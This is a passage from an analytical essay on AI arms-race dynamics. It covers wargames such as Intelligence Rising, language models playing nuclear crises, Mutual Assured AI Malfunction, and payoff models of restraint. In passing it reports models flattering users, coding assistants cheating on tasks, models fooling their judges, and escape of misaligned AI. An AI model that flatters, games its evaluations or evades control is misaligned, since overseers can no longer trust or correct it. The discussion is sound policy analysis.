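The figure of 43 is also too high. Facilitators offered a delay in almost all the games, not all of them, and a few games ended early because a team had gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. Using only the 17 games with a completed form gives a limit of 3/17, or about 18 per cent, before allowing for any similarity between the games.

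Even a corrected calculation would at best describe future sessions of the same game with similar players. Real leaders would have different information, different advisers and much more to lose, so the rate among them could be higher or lower than 7 per cent. Rubel describes a large military organisation that made a similar mistake by giving more weight to findings that came up more often in different games. The same senior experts kept attending, so any of them could turn a favourite opinion into a frequent finding by repeating it.

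### Patterns in play and events in 2026

Real events provide a check that doesn't depend on the facilitators, and one of them partly contradicts the finding on deployment. In April 2026, because of a leap in the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

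So Anthropic did hold back a valuable system, Mythos Preview, over a safety concern, which no team in Intelligence Rising did at the top level of technology. But Mythos Preview was not RTAI, and releasing it would not have ended the race. Anthropic was worried about what people might do with the model, whereas the safety roll is about whether the AI itself is safe. Anthropic could also deploy the model to some users and not others, an option the safety roll leaves out. And a company that is months ahead can wait two months without falling behind. The episode shows that companies can show restraint before the endgame, when they give up relatively little by doing so. It is still unknown whether they would do the same with a rival close behind and the outcome of the race at stake.

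The most common crime in the games was the theft of algorithms or model weights, which also only partly resembles real events. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As in the games, the leader's success helps its rivals. But a company that distils a model ends up with an imitation and doesn't obtain the original's weights. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

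It is also unclear how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In Intelligence Rising, one successful theft in the final turn could create a second contender at once. Distillation is slower, and the leader can limit it by restricting access to its best models. The accusations support the idea that leads are hard to protect, but they don't confirm that a rival will steal the decisive system at the last moment.

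The game's designers got some of the actors wrong. They gave the American side to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but by 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues conceded that small start-ups were developing the most innovative AI and the best products. The designers had chosen Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, and they assumed the partnership would last. The error matters for an agreement because a government may find it easier to bargain with one established giant than with several young companies competing for investors.

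None of these comparisons is a fair test, because an observer who already knows what happened can choose which patterns to compare. The pattern "companies race each other", for example, would fit almost any new technology. Facilitators could test their games better by publishing dated predictions from them, stating which events would prove those predictions wrong, and having somebody else score them.

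### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow and expensive. Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, which might help with the problem of small samples. In the best-known attempt, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear strikes.

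Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models, not people, and note that Payne agrees the games can't explain human decisions. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Strategists have written at length about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war that has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely end up in training data.

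A game's rules may affect whether AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players avoided war as long as they set their own aims, even after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. But their result should interest designers of AI race games, because victory conditions are the same kind of instruction.

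Another experiment produced the opposite behaviour from Payne's. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played a crisis near Svalbard against a Russia run by ChatGPT. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model kept up steady pressure but never made a nuclear threat, and that experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. The organisers had told it to count the risk of escalation as a drawback, which encouraged caution. Together, the experiments suggest that a designer can unintentionally produce a warlike or a careful AI player.

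More runs don't remove such a bias. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. In one set of their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently reproducing history instead of responding to the situation. A language model might similarly deploy AGI in every one of a thousand games because its training data includes many stories in which somebody does.

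Using several models would expose some of these habits, because models behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models differed widely in their foreign-policy recommendations and changed their advice depending on which state was acting. But the average of several models is still not a forecast of what people would do.

The most direct comparison of language models with human players used models that are now old. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, respond to a US–China crisis near Taiwan, and then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; for GPT-4 the number was 8. The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues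 call a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the prompt described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Newer models may do better, but a game about whether rivals can trust each other is of little use if the players' personalities don't matter.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis supported a result from AI-played games, that nuclear use is most plausible when a state's situation is critical but does not threaten its existence. This is a reason to take the AI games seriously as a source of ideas, though the support would be stronger if other people had run the tabletop exercises without knowing the AI games' result.

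Designers of AI race games could use language models to find out which rules matter. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) already uses them to examine theories of conflict and cooperation, including through the models' private reasoning, without claiming that they behave like leaders or states. Designers might have the same model play Intelligence Rising several hundred times, with and without a joint victory, a known last turn or a chance to inspect the rival's laboratory. They could then use their limited time with human players to test any changes that made a large difference.

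## Why an unresolved race tends to have no winner

An unresolved race is one in which the rivals reach the endgame with no working agreement on how, or whether, to proceed. The games can't show how often such a race would end badly, so this section supports the claim that it tends to have no winner with a four-step argument that readers can check without relying on the games' dice rolls.

1. The runner-up sees the leader's deployment of the most advanced AI as a threat to its existence, and attacks or sabotages the project.
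2. Racing cuts into safety work, so the leader's system may be misaligned.
3. Because of theft and near-simultaneous breakthroughs, several teams deploy, and one unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.
4. So arriving first seldom leaves the leader better off than development on agreed terms would have.

To win, the leader has to escape an attack, its own mistakes and everyone else's. The argument can therefore hold even if none of these dangers is very likely. But each step relies on assumptions that critics have challenged, sometimes successfully.

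### Why the runner-up might attack

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from deploying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect real runners-up to feel justified in doing the same. Without a treaty on what happens to other states afterwards, deployment can look like a threat to the existence of every state outside the leader's alliance. The researchers also noticed that when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, this carelessness could itself lead China to attack.

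A leader can't easily calm both fears. Better safety work makes the AI less likely to escape control, but an AI that reliably obeys Washington may frighten Beijing even more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same point in *Superintelligence Strategy* about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state endangers everyone if it loses control of a superintelligence, and still endangers its rivals if it keeps control.

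Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why a leader would struggle to avoid an attack. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival would then have good reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would lead only to a limited war. The leader would be safe if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes they do. Secrecy would also protect it, but a project that needs such huge data centres is probably impossible to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they still expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader couldn't count on winning either. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*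 gets a similar result from its simplest model, in which both sides end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

A runner-up with a motive to attack may still decide not to. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five essays that disagree about much of this. In one, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a race leads to war only if leaders want to use force and deterrence fails, meaning they decide force is worth the risk. The rules of Intelligence Rising give the runner-up a strong motive, and its players have little to fear from retaliation, so attacks are probably more common in the game than they would be in reality.

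Mueller adds that China may not have a motive to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work, and expect to make better use of it. An attack would then be counterproductive, though espionage would be a priority. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect to suddenly fall hopelessly behind.

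These views could change quickly, and they can be dangerous even when they're wrong. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that believing the other side is ahead may matter more than whether it is. Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there. Governments may also disagree about how close AGI is. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that how much time participants thought they had left depended on how they defined AGI.

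### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that the runner-up would act, but they think the expectation of sabotage could stop the leader from trying to win. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Any state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

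A rival would start with espionage to find out what to target. It might then turn to covert sabotage, such as blackmailing an employee into tampering with the training data, or hacking in to quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI was disappointing. Training results are hard to predict anyway, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered. If sabotage wasn't enough, the rival could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI.

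Protecting a project against all this would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked, it would produce a stalemate that postponed superintelligence, with no winner and no disaster. MAIM is therefore mostly compatible with the claim that an unresolved race tends to have no winner, and it proposes a way to live with that outcome. Its proponents think this would not require lengthy treaty negotiations.

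Mazarr, an expert at RAND, doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. A state that finished before its rival attacked could also prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that if the first to deploy wins everything, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system so that the other can't go first.

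Defenders of MAIM can reply that a rival needn't hit hundreds of targets. Corrupting one important training run might delay the leader by months, and in a close race that could be enough. But such sabotage is better at slowing a leader down than at deterring it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, yet covert sabotage works best when the victim thinks the failure was accidental.

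MAIM also needs more cooperation than it first seems to. Its proponents want the rivals to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside. They also recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Rivals that did all this would already have settled much of the race by agreement.

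### Making second place survivable

A state that could safely come second would have much less reason to attack the leader. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for coming second instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. The strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr proposes something similar, in which each country would promise not to attack the other's AI projects.

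These proposals conflict with MAIM, which deters by threatening sabotage and so requires data centres to remain vulnerable. A state that protected its data centres might seem to be preparing to pull ahead. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on each side being able to retaliate, not on a constant threat to attack first.

James Fearon, a political scientist, gives a reason to think that a nuclear power can already survive coming second. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

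Fearon considers both unlikely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that it could never rehearse. To use invented figures, if a strike took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. A perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because the enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or send them into its ports with underwater drones.

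If Fearon is right, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to fear conquest after losing the race, and there is much less reason to expect an attack. But both governments would have to believe this. Fearon acknowledges that AGI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, and that the steps states took to restore their deterrent could be dangerous too. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against a misaligned AI, which may have no cities to threaten.

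Another problem with the Rideout strategy is that it is a plan for the United States, which is currently ahead. American resilience would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't make coming second safer for China. China would need its own version, and the Americans would have to see it as reassuring rather than as preparation for a fight.

### Haste and safety

In Intelligence Rising, companies aiming for the top level of technology often left safety until the end. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes a similar tendency in the real industry in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that with better testing, companies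 would have fixed more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely used coding assistants cheated on their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

Governments might accept even greater risks. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race to superintelligence would tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, to avoid falling behind.

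Others think that safety and speed are compatible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management are core elements of a competitive national strategy. A serious accident could delay a country's AI programme by much longer than careful testing would. Customers also prefer reliable products, and some safety methods make models more useful. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and easier to sell.

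Competition gives a company reason to fix faults that users notice. When people complained that a version of GPT-4o was too flattering, OpenAI withdrew it. But competition gives a company much less reason to look for faults that stay hidden until long after release. Whether a developer can be both fast and safe therefore depends partly on how well it can detect misbehaviour in its models.

Brundage argued in 2025 that developers could not yet reliably understand or control their systems. Researchers were struggling to understand how the systems worked internally, and models sometimes wrote code that would pass for a solution instead of solving the problem. A company can try to correct such cheating when people notice it, but a model that has learned to convince its judges may become harder to catch as it becomes more capable.

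Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to get harder once AI does AI research without human help. Developers usually improve a product by testing it and fixing what goes wrong, but they couldn't repeatedly test the later stages of such a process at large scale without risking disaster.

Suppose a company uses a model for research, and the model works half as well on safety as on making AI more capable. If nobody notices, safety falls further behind as the company hands over more of its research. Staff could uncover the fault by giving the model similar tasks with different descriptions, but only if they suspected it and took the time to test for it. A race reduces that time, so the leader's system may well be misaligned, though nobody knows how likely this is.

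Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed on different grounds. She argues that the greatest danger is in the period before AGI, when rivals have to guess what each other can do, so shortening it might be safer. AGI could then help governments predict how their rivals would react in a crisis. However, she assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress, and the benefits depend on an AGI that gives honest and accurate advice. Openness wasn't enough to prevent a race in Intelligence Rising, where companies nearly always ended up racing when all research was public.

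### When several teams deploy

A careful leader can still suffer from another team's haste. Suppose each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chances are independent, and one unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone. The chance of a good outcome is then 70 per cent with one deployment, 49 per cent with two (0.7 × 0.7), and 34 per cent with three.

Each side's chance of building a safe AI may not be independent of the other's. A thief who copies the leader's model weights and uses them unchanged gets the leader's safety work too, so the copy will probably be safe if the original is. A thief who removes the safeguards, or steals only the algorithms and trains a new model, takes a new risk. Intelligence Rising simplifies this by giving each team its own safety roll.

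Shared safety research can also link the results. Let *c* be the chance that the shared methods determine whether all the systems are safe, so that they succeed or fail together. Otherwise they are independent. If each of *n* systems is safe with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are safe is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

| Systems deployed | No shared research (*c* = 0) | Partly shared (*c* = 0.5) | Fully shared (*c* = 1) |
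|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 52% | 70% |

In this table, sharing research helps only by linking the results. In practice, it should also make each system safer, since every team can use the best available methods. If partly shared research raises *p* to 0.8, two systems are both safe 72 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than a single system built by one team alone.

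Teams can't get this benefit by waiting until the last day to share their safety research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a team may lack the skill or time to use another team's research, and that the research may not suit a system it wasn't designed for. Some teams also keep their safety research secret because it could reveal how to build more capable AI.

Teams that share methods can also share flaws, so fully sharing research raises the chance that both systems are unsafe from 9 per cent to 30 per cent. Sharing is still worthwhile if one unsafe system is enough to ruin everything, because a second does no further harm. But if a safe system could contain an unsafe one, only one of the two would need to be safe. The chance that at least one is safe would be 91 per cent with separate research and 70 per cent with fully shared research, so it would be better for the teams to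 use different methods unless sharing made each system much safer.

The chance of a good outcome depends heavily on the assumption that one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster. If two independent systems each have a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is 49 per cent if the assumption is true and 91 per cent if it is false. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single escaped AI could be enough, partly because attackers have the advantage in biological attacks and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, and to cause serious but separate dangers that a resilient society could survive. The games can't settle this disagreement because the assumption is built into their rules.

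### A lead too long to close

The leader might be so far ahead that nobody else could deploy for years. It would then have only its own system to worry about, and could use part of its lead to make that system safer. This is the best objection to the claim that several teams will deploy, and the hope behind many proposals to win the race.

Such a lead would have to be longer than the safety work takes. The best public Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind the American ones, but automated AI research could turn a small lead into a big one, especially for the country with more computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. If this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year.

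At that speed, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. But human safety researchers would still have only three months to deal with that much change in the AI. Katzke and Futerman see this as a general problem with racing for a decisive advantage. Superintelligence would provide one only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is theoretically highest.

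The leader would also have to protect its lead from theft. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

Even if the lead was secure, the runner-up might attack because it had no other way to avoid losing. In a close race, the runner-up might expect to win and see no need to attack, but several teams would then probably deploy. A leader that avoids one of these dangers may therefore worsen the other. The invented figures below show how much the outcome depends on what the leader does with its lead. In this example, an attack always cripples the leader's project, and success means a safe deployment that isn't spoiled by another team's unsafe system.

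| Situation | Leader's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Two teams deploy, no attack | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Leader deploys alone, 0.4 chance of attack | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
| Same, but more safety work raises *p* to 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
| Same, and the chance of attack falls to 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

A long lead can make the race winnable, but only if the leader uses it to work on safety and the runner-up has little reason or ability to attack.

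### Whether arriving first pays

A low chance of success doesn't prove that the leader should have preferred an agreement. Under the invented values used earlier, winning is worth 100 points, development on agreed terms 50, coming second 20 and a disaster 0. A lone leader facing a 0.4 chance of attack has a 42 per cent chance of winning. If every failure is a disaster, the race is worth 42 points, and the leader would have done better with the agreement. But if an attack destroys only the project and leaves the leader no worse off than a state that came second, the race is worth 42 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 points, the same as the agreement. With no risk of attack, the race is worth 70.

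Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If every failure is a disaster, the leader should prefer the agreement once the chance of attack is above about 29 per cent. Development under an agreement also carries risk. Even when teams in Intelligence Rising agreed to go slowly and nobody broke the agreement, facilitators typically still rolled dice to decide the ending. Someone who expects an agreement to fail, or to produce an unsafe system anyway, should value it at less than 50 points.

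Most Americans could also lose if the United States beat China. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain so much power at home that democratic checks and balances would probably not survive. Racing makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public debate. The danger comes from an AI that does what its controllers want, so it doesn't require misalignment.

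A Cairo Review essay also says that the race has no winner and many losers, but for more immediate reasons. It blames American export controls for disruption that has cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and for obstructing international work on AI safety. These harms could leave both countries poorer and less safe, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from AGI might gladly accept them.

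### Two hard cases

The runner-up may attack even if the leader builds a safe system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to keep its adversary's power and values from becoming permanent. The fighting also reduced the chance of deploying AI safely by destroying data centres, depriving teams of researchers and safety research, and giving them a strong incentive to rush.

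Even with a perfectly safe system, a leader facing a 0.4 chance of a crippling attack would succeed only 60 per cent of the time. Safety work alone can't solve this problem, because the runner-up may be unable to check that the system is safe, and proof that it obeys its owner would not reassure a state that fears the owner. The leader would also have to persuade the runner-up that it could lose the race and remain independent.

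This case supports the claim that arriving first may not be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that nobody wins. The attacker might win, as China did in the February 2021 game, though with terrible losses.

A Chinese victory that leaves Western states independent is harder to reconcile with the claim. China would have its safe AI and a lasting advantage, the West would keep its governments, and everyone would have avoided a catastrophe. But if an agreement guaranteed Western autonomy, the race would be resolved. Without an agreement, the West would have to rely on Chinese restraint or its own nuclear weapons.

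If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would be enough to prevent conquest, and this kind of ending could be fairly common. But a state can be only partly independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that China might not let Western states build equally advanced systems. Those states might then have to use Chinese AI that followed the Chinese government's principles on matters such as censorship. Western states would probably have done better under an agreement, but China might not have. The reverse would be true if the United States won and left China independent.

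### How strong a claim survives

An AI race can have a winner. A leader can win if it has a long and secure lead, uses that lead to work on safety, and faces a rival that can accept second place. An attacker can also win, and some victories would leave the loser in a tolerable position.

The claim is much more plausible for a close race in which both governments believe coming second would be fatal. Even then, it requires that developers can't reliably find dangerous faults in the time they have, and that one unsafe system can do damage that safe systems can't contain or repair. Under these conditions, the leader would probably have done better by developing AI on agreed terms, provided the agreement held. The argument depends heavily on whether safe systems could contain an unsafe one, which is where the evidence is weakest.

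The claim that an unresolved race tends to have no winner is most troubling for people who want to race because they expect AGI to be decisive. If China's leaders expect the same, they have a strong motive to attack an American project that is about to succeed. If AGI won't be decisive, the race is less dangerous, but winning is also worth less.

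## Why both sides may race anyway

Two governments can both expect a race to leave them worse off and still race, because each controls only its own decision. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose American officials think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lose control of it and threaten human survival, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. They consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own, whether China loses control of it or uses it to dominate them. If they care only about their own country's survival, they should build. Chinese officials who reason the same way should build too, even though both governments would prefer that nobody did.

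A promise of restraint can help only if a state would rather hold back when it trusts its rival to do the same. Game theorists check this with a table of payoffs.

### Two payoff tables

Each government chooses whether to restrain its AI development or race, without knowing what the other has chosen. From one government's point of view there are four possible outcomes, with these values:

- *a* if both restrain
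- *b* if it races and the rival restrains
- *c* if it restrains and the rival races
- *d* if both race

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does. The numbers below are invented, and each cell lists our own payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| We race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a side earns 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it earns 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, even if both understand that they would get 4 each by holding back.

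In a trust dilemma, restraint is best if the rival also restrains. Only *b* has to change, from 5 to 3.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government that races alone might do worse than it would under mutual restraint, because it could lose control of its AI system or provoke an attack. If so, there are two stable outcomes. If both governments hold back, neither gains by starting to race, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone.

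### How sure a state has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are then

restrain: *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*

race: *qb* + (1 − *q*)*d*

Restraint is worth more when *q*(*a* − *b*) is greater than (1 − *q*)(*d* − *c*). If *a* is greater than *b*, that means

*q* > (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*))

Here *a* − *b* is what a state loses by racing when its rival would have held back, and *d* − *c* is what it loses by holding back while its rival races. In the trust dilemma above, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. If *b* is 5, holding back is never the better choice, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back.

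Suppose each government in the trust dilemma is 60 per cent sure that the other will restrain. Each then expects 2.4 points from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so both race, even though both want the same agreement and think the other would probably keep it. A government that learns its rival is only 60 per cent sure should expect the rival to race, which gives it an even stronger reason to race itself.

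Making second place more tolerable, by raising *c* from 0 to 1, lowers the threshold from two-thirds to a half. A state that could safely come second would therefore need less proof of its rival's good behaviour.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that governments know this, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. Because such a race would risk war and loss of control, they conclude that even the leader should prefer mutual restraint. In their table, *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 0 and *d* is 1. These figures fit their argument if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. The threshold is then 1/9, so a state should show restraint if it thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that its rival will too.

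That result depends heavily on the low value of *b*. If *b* were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, even though mutual restraint would still be worth 10 points and mutual racing 1. So, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman say, a wider gap between those two outcomes doesn't always lower the threshold. Someone who agrees that a two-sided race would be terrible may still think a one-sided race would go rather well, and would then need much more reassurance.

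### What verification can change

Inspections can raise *q*, a government's confidence that its rival is restraining itself. Suppose *q* starts at 50 per cent and inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If they have probability *s* of finding a secret project when one exists, a clean report raises *q* to 1/(2 − *s*). The table shows how high *s* has to be.

| Payoffs (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Confidence needed | Share of secret projects inspectors must be able to find |
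|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0, 1 | 11% | None, since 50% confidence is already enough |
| 4, 3, 0, 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4, 3.8, 0, 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 4, 5, 0, 2 | Restraint never pays | No share is enough |

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification could work even if it is far from perfect, as long as racing alone is clearly worse than mutual restraint. When the two are nearly equal, inspectors have to catch almost every violation.

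In the prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't help, but a timely response can change the payoffs. Suppose a state that catches its rival racing can join the race in time for both to get 2 points. If each has a 50 per cent chance of catching the other, a state that cheats can expect 3.5 points instead of 5, and its rival can expect 1 point instead of 0. Mutual restraint is still worth 4. The game is now a trust dilemma, in which each state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above two-thirds. Cheating becomes worse than mutual restraint once the chance of timely detection is above one-third. Detecting the breach after the rival has finished would not change the payoffs.

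### RAND's model of whether to accelerate

In the RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), whether both countries race depends on how the benefit of being first compares with the danger of haste. Two identical countries each choose baseline development or accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, here called *K*, that represents dangers such as misaligned AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war.

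Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

before subtracting *K*. If *G* is greater than *K*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *G* is smaller, it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Putting their payoffs into the threshold formula gives a simple result: restraint pays when the probability that the rival restrains exceeds *G*/*K*.

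Suppose being first is worth 100 points and being second 20, and a cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. Then *G* is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared cost is 20, each country should accelerate whatever the other does. If the shared cost is 36, the threshold is two-thirds, and if it is 240, the threshold is 10 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI arriving in any round with probability 1 − *p*. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary progress. When countries commit to one speed until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable if

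((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*G* − *K*) < *C* − *F*

where *C* is the return in each round when both are cautious, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With a *G* of 24 and a *K* of 20, caution would fail in a single round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, however, cautious development has to earn less than half a point more per round to make up for this. At 50 per cent it has to earn more than 4 points extra, and at 80 per cent more than 16. An agreement that is easy to keep while AGI seems distant may become much harder to keep as it approaches.

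Cooperation is also more fragile if both countries know when the contest will end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round. Threatening to retaliate in the last round therefore can't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. With no known last round, patient countries can cooperate because each can punish a breach later. Players of Intelligence Rising know that their session will soon end, so they face the version less favourable to cooperation.

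This simple model relies on some strong assumptions. Both countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks, and one country's acceleration does the full damage even if the cautious country finishes first. If two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, each would have less reason to accelerate in response to the other.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

A larger shared catastrophe makes restraint easier in RAND's model. But Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger catastrophe won't stop a race that has already begun, because the second country suffers the catastrophe too.

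Suppose the first country to deploy gains 100 points if the system is safe, and the other gains nothing. Deploying uses up 10 points, and each country loses 200 if the system is misaligned. The system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying first is then worth 50 − 100 − 10, or −60 points, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. A country should therefore deploy, although it expects to lose by it. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, deploying would be worth −160 and waiting −200, so deploying would still be 40 points better. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can keep the peace.

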